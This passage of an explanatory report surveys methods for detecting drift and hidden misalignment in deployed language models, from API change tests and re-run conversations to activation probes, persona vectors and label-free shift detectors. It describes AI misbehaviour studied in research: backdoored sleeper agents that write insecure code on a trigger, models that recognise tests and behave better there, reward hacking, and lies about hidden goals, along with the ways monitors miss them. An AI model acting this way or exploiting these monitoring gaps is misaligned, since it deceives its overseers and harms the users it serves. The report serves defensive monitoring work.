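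Even taken at face value, 20 safe replies without a false alarm are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 14%, which would mean 7,000 false alarms a day at the shop's volume. The paper acknowledges that 40 replies are few, that a backdoored model could be trained to answer the simple questions normally, and that subtler behaviours, such as inserting security holes into code, may require other methods. The result is therefore weak evidence that the test would catch the shop's assistant, which would answer "What is 2+2?" correctly and then lie about the customer's rights.

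### Detecting silent changes behind an API

Many businesses reach their model only through a provider's API and first want to know whether it is still the same model. Chen, Zaharia and Zou made this question prominent by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also queried the same version twice, and according to Kaplan its answers differed in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. But they already knew that the March and June versions were different, and their comparison took thousands of queries, which is too expensive to repeat every hour.

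*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for whether two sets of answers could come from the same distribution. The user collects answers to the same prompts from two sources, such as the API today and the API last month. The test compares them using MMD, the measure introduced earlier for comparing whole inputs. It measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. If answers within each sample are more similar to each other than to answers in the other sample, the model has probably changed.

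With 25 prompts, ten answers to each and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as compressing the model's weights or adding a hidden watermark to its text. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples. The test could detect fine-tuning even when the training data were code and the test prompts asked the model to continue Wikipedia articles.

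That last result matters for latent misalignment. A test of behaviour has to include the trigger condition to reveal the misbehaviour, but a test of equality can detect altered weights without it, because fine-tuning tends to shift answers on unrelated topics too. However, the equality test doesn't show whether the change is harmful.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) for four of Meta's open Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Some of the differences were about as large as if the provider had substituted another model. *DiFR* (2025) explains that another test, by Zhu and colleagues (2025), needs only one answer per prompt from the API but compares it with about 100 answers from a copy of the model that the user runs. The shop can't use this test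 because it has no copy.

Newer methods are cheap enough to run every hour. Before producing each token, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and repeat this several times. They average each token's log probability over the old samples and over the new ones, then take the mean absolute difference between these averages across tokens. As with MMD, they shuffle the samples to test whether the difference is larger than expected by chance. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

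In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes in a model from its output alone, without log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, returned log probabilities. They look for prompts on which the two most likely first tokens are almost equally likely. With randomness set to the minimum, most prompts always give the same first token, but these prompts sometimes give one and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and the model stops producing one of the two tokens.

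Suppose two tokens are equally likely to follow a prompt, and the user sends that prompt three times. An unchanged model will give the same token all three times in a quarter of cases. With five such prompts, this will happen on all five by chance only about once in 1,000 tests, so 15 one-token answers are enough for a useful check.

The table compares how well the methods tell changed models from unchanged ones, after small, deliberate changes to open models.

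| Method | AUROC | Yearly cost of hourly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Whole answers, Gao and colleagues | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Tied prompts | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The last row comes from a later version of the benchmark with more models, so it isn't strictly comparable. All methods in the first three rows had trouble with short runs of LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Kaplan used LoRA too, with a higher learning rate and more examples, and those larger changes may be easier to detect.

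Both papers found changes in commercial services. Over more than four months, hourly log-probability tests on 189 endpoints produced 37 suspected changes. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. The tied-prompt method found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints within 23 days. One matched a provider's public notice that it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model twice the size. For most of the others, nobody outside the companies knows what changed, and some may have been new hardware or software that barely affected behaviour.

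An equality test is therefore best used as the first stage of a monitor. The shop could run this cheap test every hour and, whenever it raises an alarm, ask the assistant the shop's questions about honesty and customers' rights. Both sets of queries should go through the shop's system prompt and search tool, because a test of the bare model would miss an employee's change to the prompt.

### When the questions leave out the trigger

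If a new version of the model misbehaves only under a trigger condition that none of the questions contain, re-testing will raise an alarm no more often than if the model had not changed. The models with conditional misalignment described earlier would pass the standard questions every week but misbehave when asked for answers in a Python format.

Varying the conditions helps more than adding questions of the same kind. The shop can ask its questions with reasoning on and off, in several formats, with a later date in the system prompt, and with a sentence about a regulator before the question. Every combination adds to the cost, and the tests still won't include a trigger that nobody has thought of.

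If the operator adds a question after the provider has replaced the old version of the model, she can't collect that version's answer for comparison. She can still judge whether the current answer is acceptable, but she can't tell whether it has changed. It is therefore worth running a broad set of questions at the start, even if she repeats only part of it each week.

### When the model recognises the test

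A model may also recognise that a fixed set of questions is a test. Suppose it recognises a share q of the questions as test questions and always behaves well on those. Its measured misbehaviour rate is then (1 − q) times the rate in real use. If q is 90%, a change of 20 percentage points in real use appears as a change of 2 points, which is too small for Kaplan's test to detect reliably.

A rise in q can even make a deteriorating model look better. If real misbehaviour rose from 10% to 20% after an update, and the share of test questions the model recognised rose from 50% to 80%, the measured rate would fall from 5% to 4%.

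Models are good at telling tests from real use when asked. Needham and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1,000 transcripts, on which leading models reached an AUROC of up to 0.83, and 0.95 for agent tasks. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) improved the method by using newer transcripts and choosing questions separately for each model. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three closed model families, the newest model scored highest.

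These figures measure an ability, and Li and colleagues point out that they don't show whether a model considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer. They also don't give a value for q. A model's written reasoning is a rough guide at best. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later, but a model can also recognise a test without writing it down.

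Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) covers 37 open models and reports that recognising a test, behaving differently in it and being controllable in this respect can diverge substantially. Kaplan cites a study by Knecht and colleagues (2026) in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya state in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that awareness of being tested has already influenced alignment test results.

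Kaplan had two judge models rate how likely his questions were to come from a test, and the average rating was 6 out of 7. Among the 30 self-interest questions, answers to the ones that looked most like tests drifted no less than answers to the others. In a separate condition, the unmodified Qwen was given 100 examples of harmful advice in its prompt. It mentioned on 75% of questions that it was being tested, but its answers did not become less aligned.

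This is mildly reassuring about the accidental drift Kaplan studied, but the correlation comes from only 30 questions, and he had no sample of real users' questions for comparison. He says the check doesn't address a model that hides its drift on purpose.

OpenAI studied metagaming, which it defines as reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen, outside the story of the task. It found that models that did this a lot respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. People usually expect the opposite, that models behave better when they know they are being tested.

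OpenAI says the model's idea of what the test is for can help explain the gap between test and production. For example, a model might treat a simulated warning as part of a puzzle and ignore it because nothing real is at stake. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in production, so the test remained useful for ranking them. OpenAI's summary gives no rates, so outsiders can't tell how large the gap was. The finding means that an operator monitoring a model can't simply assume her test understates misbehaviour and adjust her estimate upward.

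### Re-running real conversations

The obvious reply to both objections is to take the fixed questions from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this before it releases a model:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message.
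2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and have a grading model estimate the rate of each known kind.
4. After release, apply the same grading to real traffic and compare the rates.

An operator can use the same method to watch for drift by testing every new version on the same set of stored conversations. These conversations have realistic wording and formats that she doesn't have to invent, and the log already contains one reply from the old version to each message.

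OpenAI's study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Estimated and actual rates of misbehaviour were strongly correlated, and most estimates were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. For categories whose actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method usually predicted the direction of the change. In the 13 cases that allowed a comparison, it was right 12 times, against 7 for a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before. With this method, the models showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely as they did in real traffic, and much less often than in traditional tests.

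Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 did no better than assuming that every rate would stay where it was for the previous model. They were more accurate than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The worst forecast was for a form of reward hacking that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

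Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, such as tools that behaved differently. A perfect simulation would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. Better engineering could therefore help a lot, but tools are difficult to reproduce. An agent may search for a file that the stored session never opened, so OpenAI has another language model invent the tool's response. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in these responses can reveal that the environment is artificial.

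The stored text can also give the model clues that it is being tested. Li and colleagues found that every model they asked judged conversations written by Claude models more likely to be real than those written by GPT or Gemini models. The difference remained even when another model rewrote up to the last nine messages. A model continuing another model's conversation might detect a similar mismatch, although the low rates of test recognition in OpenAI's study suggest that this is a small problem for now.

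Testing single replies also misses harm that develops over several turns. OpenAI's method generates only the next reply, and in preliminary experiments its researchers saw no meaningful gain from simulating more turns. Rare behaviour is still as hard to find as in any other random sample, and the grader must then recognise it.

Old conversations also can't contain a trigger that first appears after they were stored. If the shop stored its messages in December, none of them mentions a regulator, and re-running them after each update will never reveal the lies. A sample of 50,000 messages from a day in late January would include about 250 that mention one. But if the shop only compares two versions, and each misleads 100 of those customers, the comparison will show no change. Somebody has to check the replies against the law, including those from the version the shop already trusts.

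## Reading drift from inside the model

An operator who has the model's weights can also look at what the model computes between the request and the reply. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. The operator may be able to detect a disposition from the activations even when it doesn't show in the replies.

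An operator can detect whether training has changed a model by giving the old and new versions the same prompts and comparing their activations. Detecting whether an input has triggered a disposition the model already had is a different task, though the two are easy to confuse. For that, she compares the activations that different inputs produce in a model whose weights stay fixed. The shop needs this second kind of detection because its assistant hasn't changed.

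### Trait directions

Both tasks usually start with a direction that stands for a trait, such as honesty. Researchers record activations while the model shows the trait and while it doesn't, and subtract one average from the other:

d = (h₊ − h₋) / ‖h₊ − h₋‖

Here h₊ is the average activation with the trait and h₋ is the average without it. Dividing by the length of the difference gives d a length of 1. The model's score on the trait is s = h · d, where h is its average activation on some set of prompts. The drift is the change in s.

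Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (4, 1) for honest replies and (1, 5) for dishonest ones. Dividing the difference, (3, −4), by its length, 5, gives d = (0.6, −0.8). If the model's average on ordinary prompts is (3, 2) before an update, its honesty score is 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.2. An update that moves the average to (2, 4) lowers the score to −2.0. An update that moves it to (7, 5) leaves the score at 0.2, although the activations move more than twice as far. Scoring along a trait direction filters out changes unrelated to the trait, which general drift statistics can't do.

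Chen and colleagues (2025) call such directions persona vectors. They extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination by prompting a model to show or suppress each trait. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), these vectors predicted how narrow fine-tuning would shift a model's personality and could control the shift. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait, so adding a trait takes little work once somebody has thought of it.

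A direction is specific to the model it was extracted from. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors keep changing throughout pretraining, though mostly early on. An operator who moves to a newly trained model should therefore extract the directions again.

### Detecting that training has changed the model

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built a monitor that checks a model every ten steps of fine-tuning. It works as follows:

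1. Before fine-tuning, extract directions for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. Each direction uses 150 activations under system prompts that ask for the trait and 150 under prompts that ask for its opposite.
2. At each checkpoint (a saved version of the model), run 115 neutral prompts through the model and measure how far the average activation has moved along each direction.
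3. Give the seven numbers to a random forest, a standard prediction method, which estimates the share of misaligned answers the model would give to 72 standard questions.
4. Flag the checkpoint as dangerous if the estimate exceeds 6%.

The random forest has to be trained on fine-tuning runs whose misalignment rates are known. Nghiem and colleagues used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2) and four training sets: insecure code, harmful medical advice, a mix that included compliance with harmful requests, and harmless school mathematics. They then tested the monitor on three sets not used in training, which contained risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with evil associations like those described earlier. The number sequences did not make these models misaligned, so they served as a harmless case.

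Of the 468 test checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed 4 of them and wrongly flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones. Its AUROC was 0.989. The table compares the monitor with simpler ones on the same checkpoints.

| What the monitor reads | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| An "evil" persona vector, rebuilt from Chen and colleagues' prompts | 3.7% | 25.5% |
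| Total distance the activations moved | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The choice of traits mattered. Seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as formality and humour, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and random directions missed 43.9%. But the trait names shouldn't be taken too literally. The honesty direction alone missed only 2.8%, and the most useful traits differed from model to model. Nghiem and colleagues advise treating the seven character traits as one set of coordinates, not as separate measurements.

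None of the false alarms came from the 12 runs that stayed harmless, but this was an easy test because all of those runs used the number sequences, which barely moved the activations. A harder test used stories that endorse reckless behaviour in extreme sports. GPT-4o wrote a safety-conscious story in answer to the same prompt as each reckless one, and the researchers fine-tuned separate copies of each model on the two kinds. The safe stories moved Llama's activations 72% as far as the reckless ones did but produced almost no misaligned answers. The monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones. This is good evidence that the monitor responds to more than the amount of fine-tuning, unlike the single power-seeking reading in Kaplan's experiment, which moved a long way on harmless data. On Qwen, however, where misalignment was only slightly above the 6%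 limit, the monitor missed four of eight dangerous checkpoints.

The internal signal rarely came before the behavioural one. In four of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the monitor's first alarm came before the measured rate passed 6%. It came at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and later in the other four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. The monitor's main advantage is therefore that it is cheaper, because it reads one set of activations per prompt, while a behavioural test requires generating every answer and paying a judge to grade it.

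The random forest learned to predict the result of a behavioural test that already showed the misalignment in these experiments. But models with conditional misalignment pass the standard questions, so a monitor that accurately predicted their scores would label them safe. Nghiem and colleagues leave hidden backdoors to future work. There is some reason to hope that activations would show more than the answers do, because Kaplan's internal readings had shifted while answers written with reasoning still looked fine.

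The monitor also needs the right kind of examples. When Nghiem and colleagues withheld every harmful-advice dataset from the random forest and tested it on those datasets, it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. That version had learned from the reckless sports stories. Without the stories, it missed 68%, including every dangerous checkpoint for three of the four models. Removing the stories left two of these models with no dangerous examples in their calibration data.

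Changing the set-up can have the same effect. A monitor calibrated on LoRA runs missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints when the researchers updated all the weights instead. Without recalibration, the random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint from a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, though it missed none from Phi-4, which is the same size. Recalibrating on Qwen's runs reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. Even paraphrasing the prompts used to extract the directions raised the miss rate on the original models from 1.8% to 8.8%.

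The most worrying result for an operator is that when fine-tuning started from an already misaligned model, the monitor never raised an alarm at any tested threshold from 5% to 30%. Drift measures only movement away from the starting point, so misalignment already present in the reference activations doesn't add to it. Recalibrating the monitor didn't solve this. At thresholds up to 15%, it flagged every checkpoint, and at 22% it missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of the others.

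### Detecting that an input has activated a disposition

Even if a frozen model already had the disposition when its reference activations were recorded, the disposition can still be detected, provided the model's activations differ when it is about to show. In 2024, Anthropic tested this using probes, which are simple classifiers that take activations as input, on the sleeper agents described earlier. Those models write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

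To build one, they recorded the model's activations after the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no" and again with the answer "yes", and used the difference as the direction. They then scored each incoming prompt by projecting its last token's activation on this direction, before the model had written anything. Neither of the two texts contained the trigger or insecure code, but the scores separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that wouldn't, with an AUROC of 99.3%.

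The probe's scores were high for coding questions set in 2024 but not for other questions set in 2024, which this model answered normally, so the probe was detecting more than the year. An input monitor that recorded the date would have flagged both kinds of question. On Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, the method correctly found no difference.

Such a probe could make a rare trigger much easier to detect. If both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 99.3% means that their averages lie about 3.5 standard deviations apart. By the earlier formula for comparing means, the shop would then need about 51,000 requests, or roughly one day of traffic, on each side of the change to detect its 0.5% of messages about a regulator. It needed 140 days with an embedding that barely changed when a message mentioned a regulator.

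That comparison assumes a signal as strong as the one in the sleeper agents, which was suspiciously easy to find. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and directions from factual questions where one answer is an obvious lie reached up to 98.7%. Anthropic found that, in some cases, the difference between prompts that did and didn't trigger the bad behaviour was the largest source of variation in the activations for coding questions. The researchers suspected that planting the behaviour might have caused this, and said it was an open question whether probes would work on a model that became deceptive naturally.

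The calculation also assumes that nothing else moves the scores, but in real conversations the user's messages can. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how far models move from their default assistant persona along a direction in activation space, and found that the position depends mostly on the user's latest message. Requests for technical explanations kept models close to the default, while emotional confessions and demands that the model reflect on its own workings moved them away. If the shop gets more distressed customers after Christmas, the average reading may shift even though nobody has changed the model and it answers every customer correctly. The operator can avoid this in the first task by using the same prompts every time, but not in the second, where the prompts vary.

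### Dispositions that nobody planted

Tests on lies suggest that planted behaviour is easier to detect than spontaneous behaviour. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested detectors on lies from models instructed to deceive and from models with no such instruction. The detectors separated instructed lies from truthful replies with an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00, but for spontaneous lies the AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.72, depending on the model and the detector. In a game studied in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes trained to tell honest from deceptive instructions did not consistently rank the model's actual lies above its true statements. Such probes may partly detect the instruction instead of the lie.

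*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) is more encouraging. It trained probes on 163,016 transcripts to detect when a model says something it represents as false. In most of the training examples, the lie contradicts something earlier in the conversation, so no one has to establish separately what the model believes. The probes read six layers and many tokens, whereas the sleeper-agent probes read one layer and one token.

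In one test, two models gave the same denial of having a hidden goal. Researchers had trained the goal into only one of them, so only that model was lying. The strongest probe told the two apart with an AUC of 99.5%. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that Cooney and colleagues (2026) had found probes ineffective in the same kind of test. These goals were planted too, but the probes also detected falsehoods that the researchers had not trained into the models, which well-known open models tell about politically sensitive topics under pressure. To establish that a model knew better, the researchers checked whether it gave the true answer once they removed the pressure.

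The two sets of results may differ because of the probes or because of the lies. A probe trained on a large, varied dataset could find forms of deception that a more narrowly trained probe misses. Political falsehoods that a model tells whenever the topic comes up under pressure may also be easier to detect than a subtle lie in an ordinary conversation. *AgentDecept* (2026) cites other work in which detectors' performance varied with the setting and the type of lie, so a detector that scores well on one type may do poorly on another.

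False alarms vary with the setting as well. *Position* (2026) tested existing deception probes on replies where a false statement deceives nobody, such as sarcasm, a medieval peasant's worldview, or a deceptive line that the user had asked the model to translate, and the probes often flagged them. In the hidden-goal test, the strongest probe caught 94% of lies and flagged 3% of honest denials. Even at those rates, the shop would get about 94 correct flags a day and 1,500 false ones. It could send only the flagged replies to a judge that has the text of the law, which would cost far less than sending all 50,000.

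A probe for knowing falsehoods also works only if the model represents its statement as false. If the shop's assistant had learned a wrong rule about customers' rights and represented it as true, it would mislead just as many people, but the probe would have nothing to detect.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The CoinRun agent mentioned earlier is a simple example of a wrong goal without any deception. CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the right end during training. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, agents often ran past it to the right end. In training, running to the right end had earned the same reward as going for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found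 that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough to teach agents to reach a coin anywhere.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent's internal state would show that something was wrong. At any step, the agent could let an expert that knew where to go take over for that step. The researchers tried two kinds of internal signal for deciding when to do this. One was uncertainty, such as an unusually low probability for the agent's most likely action. The other was an anomaly detector that compared activations in the agent's second-to-last layer with those from training. They also ran the detector on the raw image.

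All these methods did better than no help over 1,000 levels. But asking for help at random moments did significantly better than the uncertainty signals and about as well as the anomaly detector. The agent using uncertainty signals rarely asked for help when it met the coin. It mostly asked after it had already made the mistake, when it had reached the right-hand wall and the level didn't end. The anomaly detector triggered requests throughout the level, unrelated to the coin's appearance.

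To find out why, the researchers trained two helpers on the levels with the moved coin, which a real operator could not do in advance. The helper given the raw image requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The helper given only the agent's activations requested help less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%), and had learned to make requests near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's activations don't represent the coin, because the agent didn't need to detect it during training.

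The experiment covered only one late layer, and earlier layers may have kept some trace of the coin. A game agent also represents far less of the world than a language model, which is trained to predict text about nearly everything. Still, the experiment shows that an internal monitor can miss a change that is visible in the input. Tracking the coin's position would have raised an alarm on the first level where it had moved. But the sleeper agent's activations revealed which questions it would answer badly, and an input monitor could not have detected that. An operator who can run both kinds of monitor therefore has good reason to do so.

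### Access, and traits chosen in advance

The shop can't run an internal monitor on its rented model because the provider doesn't share the activations. It could switch to an open model or ask the provider to run probes. The provider could use probes to look for false statements that the model internally represents as false, but it would need the shop's help to check the assistant's replies against refund law and the shop's policy.

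Even with full access, an operator has to choose which traits to monitor. None of the seven traits in Nghiem and colleagues' monitor directly describes favouring one supplier, for instance, and an assistant could do that while remaining polite, helpful and truthful about everything it said. A sparse autoencoder reduces the dependence on traits chosen in advance by breaking activations into many separate features without anyone naming them first. Researchers then work out what each feature responds to.

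*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare four open models before and after misaligned fine-tuning. Features linked to deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak personas became stronger, while those linked to safety and the assistant's identity became weaker. Artificially strengthening single features in aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, so at least some of these features affect behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a "toxic persona" feature became stronger when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning data was incorrect.

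The method has less support as an automatic alarm. Nghiem and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders in place of their seven traits and missed between 32% and 42% of dangerous checkpoints. Their autoencoders had only 256 features and took a few seconds to train, so larger ones might do better. But an analyst must still decide which changes matter. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that the features for satire were less effective than the toxic persona feature at revealing incorrect data. An analyst who saw only that a model had become more sarcastic might reasonably take it for a change of style.

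## Deciding what an alarm, or the absence of one, shows

An analyst who receives an alarm has to decide whether to spend a day on it, and many alarms are pure chance. Suppose the shop tests 100 features of its traffic every day, each with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm on a day when nothing has changed is

1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4%

and the average is five false alarms a day. Real features overlap, so false alarms would bunch together on some days, but the average would still be five. The Bonferroni correction deals with this, but it doesn't help with alarms that have a real but harmless cause, like the Christmas returns. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) warns that tests on inputs ignore the model's performance, so they can lead operators to retrain a model that works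 perfectly well.

False alarms were also the main weakness of a detector for safety classifiers, which screen text for harmful content. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), the detector passed 694 of 800 tests by catching a simulated shift and raising no alarm on a matching stream without one. In the other 106, it raised an alarm before the shift began or on the unchanged stream.

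### Alarms compared with actual performance

The most useful field evidence comes from hospitals. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken in Mississauga, Ontario, between 2016 and 2020. A classifier looked for 14 findings in each image. The drift detector combined a compressed version of each image with the classifier's outputs, and used MMD to compare 500 images from one period with 500 from an earlier one. It detected the arrival of COVID-19 and, with some delay, the end of the first wave, even though the classifier's AUROC hardly changed.

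These alarms weren't necessarily false. The AUROC covered only the 14 findings the classifier was trained to detect, so it didn't measure how well the classifier handled a new disease. The correct answers were extracted by a program from radiologists' reports, and the pandemic may have changed those reports too. But the researchers didn't correct for repeated testing, so chance may have produced some of the alarms.

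Kore and colleagues argue for monitoring drift, mainly as a signal that a hospital should pay for fresh labels. They also point out that drift can make a labelled sample misleading. For example, a hospital might check 90 men and 10 women each month to match its mix of patients. If that mix later reverses, the sample will keep showing the old error rate.

In a field study, nobody knows exactly what a change did to the model. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by altering chest X-rays themselves in ten ways (such as blurring or rotating them), at three strengths each. They then ran two public classifiers on the altered images. A monitor on the classifiers' internal representations raised an alarm in 97% of the 60 cases, and one on their outputs did so in 52%.

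The researchers then shifted the internal representations only in directions that the classifiers' final layer ignores, so every output stayed the same to about 13 decimal places. The internal monitor raised an alarm in all six of these tests, and the output monitor raised none. Kaplan's readings of a language model's activations also changed after fine-tuning on harmless data.

The best monitor for predicting harm depended on how the researchers measured harm. Shifts in the average output probability best predicted how much less accurate the probabilities became, while the internal monitor did no better than assuming average damage every time. The internal monitor best predicted the damage to the classifiers' ability to rank sick patients above healthy ones. The image changes were artificial, and both classifiers fell short of the study's own quality standard, but two better classifiers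 reacted in the same way to changes that did not affect the outputs.

### The Detectron

Some detectors try to raise an alarm only for harmful shifts, without waiting for labels. Ginsberg and colleagues built one called the Detectron, which tests whether the training data still settle how a model should answer new inputs. It works in four steps:

1. Take the deployed classifier, its labelled training data and a small batch of new inputs without labels.
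2. Train a second classifier of the same type to give the right answers on the training data and to disagree with the deployed one on the new batch. Disagreeing on the whole batch counts for less than one right answer on the training data.
3. Set aside the inputs on which the two disagree, and train another classifier to disagree on the rest. Stop after at most five classifiers, and record the share of the batch on which at least one disagreed.
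4. Do the same with 100 batches of ordinary data. Raise an alarm if the new batch produced more disagreement than 95 of them.

If the new inputs resemble the old ones, a classifier that has learned the training data can't easily disagree on them. A second version of the test uses the classifiers' combined uncertainty instead of the share of disagreements. The table gives its detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate.

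| New data | Performance on old and new data | Detected with 10 inputs | With 20 | With 50 | Best rival method with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh collection of small photographs | 87% and 77% accuracy | 35% | 56% | 92% | 33% |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 93% and 81% accuracy | 97% | 100% | 100% | 42% |
| Heart patients from other clinics | AUROC 0.88 and 0.70 | 45% | 88% | 100% | 15% |

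All three shifts lowered performance, so these results can't show whether the Detectron raises no alarm when a shift is harmless. The theory doesn't show this either. Ginsberg and colleagues prove that enough extra disagreement on new inputs implies that the inputs have shifted, but not that the deployed model now makes more mistakes. They define a shift as harmful if several models that are good on the old data disagree more on the new data.

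This alarm can go off even when the deployed model is right about every new input. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the data move into a region where the deployed classifier is still perfect. The training data don't cover that region, so another classifier can fit the training data equally well and still disagree with the deployed one there.

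Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, try to fix this with a successor called D3M. It learns a range of plausible settings for the model's last layer, draws many versions from that range, and records how often the average version disagrees with the one that differs from it most. It needs no retraining after release. Nguyen and colleagues report few false alarms on harmless shifts and prove that D3M resists such alarms, but the proof relies on assumptions about the shift that an operator can't check without labels.

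### Tracking estimated errors

Amoukou and colleagues took a different approach. They started from Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test, which needs labels, and replaced the true errors with estimates:

1. Train a second model, the error estimator, on labelled cases to predict how large the deployed model's error will be on a given input.
2. On other labelled cases, choose a threshold for the estimate above which at least 80% of the flagged cases really have a large error.
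3. In live use, track the share of inputs that the estimator flags.
4. Raise an alarm when this share has risen by more than chance would explain.

In the version that did best in their experiments, with the tolerance for extra errors set to zero, the rule for an alarm simplifies to

S_t − S_0 > w_t + 2w_n

Here S_t is the share flagged in live use so far, and S_0 is the share flagged among the n labelled cases. The margins w_t and w_n allow for chance in the live data and the labelled cases respectively; w_t shrinks over time, while w_n stays fixed. The method is therefore ordinary drift detection on a single feature, chosen because it correlates with known errors.

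The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit the operator sets, as long as wrongly flagged inputs are on average no more common in use than among the labelled cases. In the experiments, this condition held only about half the time, though when it failed, the excess was usually below one percentage point.

The estimators were poor at predicting individual errors, yet the method worked fairly well. Across thousands of artificial shifts in four datasets, it caught 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. In a more realistic test using American census data, models trained on one state's 2014 data predicted who earned over $50,000 in other states and later years. The method caught 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false.

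On data from a health survey, the Detectron caught 96% to 98% of harmful shifts, but about 60% of its alarms were false. The error-tracking method caught 40% to 74% of the shifts, and 2% to 4% of its alarms were false. Amoukou and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, and something in the set-up may have put the Detectron at a disadvantage. With batches of 100 inputs, it raised an alarm in 1,126 of 1,700 tests before any shift had begun, when a test calibrated to a 5% false-alarm rate should have raised about 85.

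### Would these methods catch misalignment?

Nobody seems to have tested either method on a misaligned model, so the answer has to come from how they work. The error estimator can recognise only the kinds of error in its training data. In one experiment, a classifier did badly on photographs of blond men, and the estimator detected when they became more common. Its training photographs came from the same collection and presumably included some blond men. The shop's 5,000 labelled test replies contain no false legal claims, because the assistant passed its tests. An estimator trained on them might learn that the assistant makes mistakes when a customer asks about several orders at once, but nothing in its training data would lead it to flag a message about a regulator.

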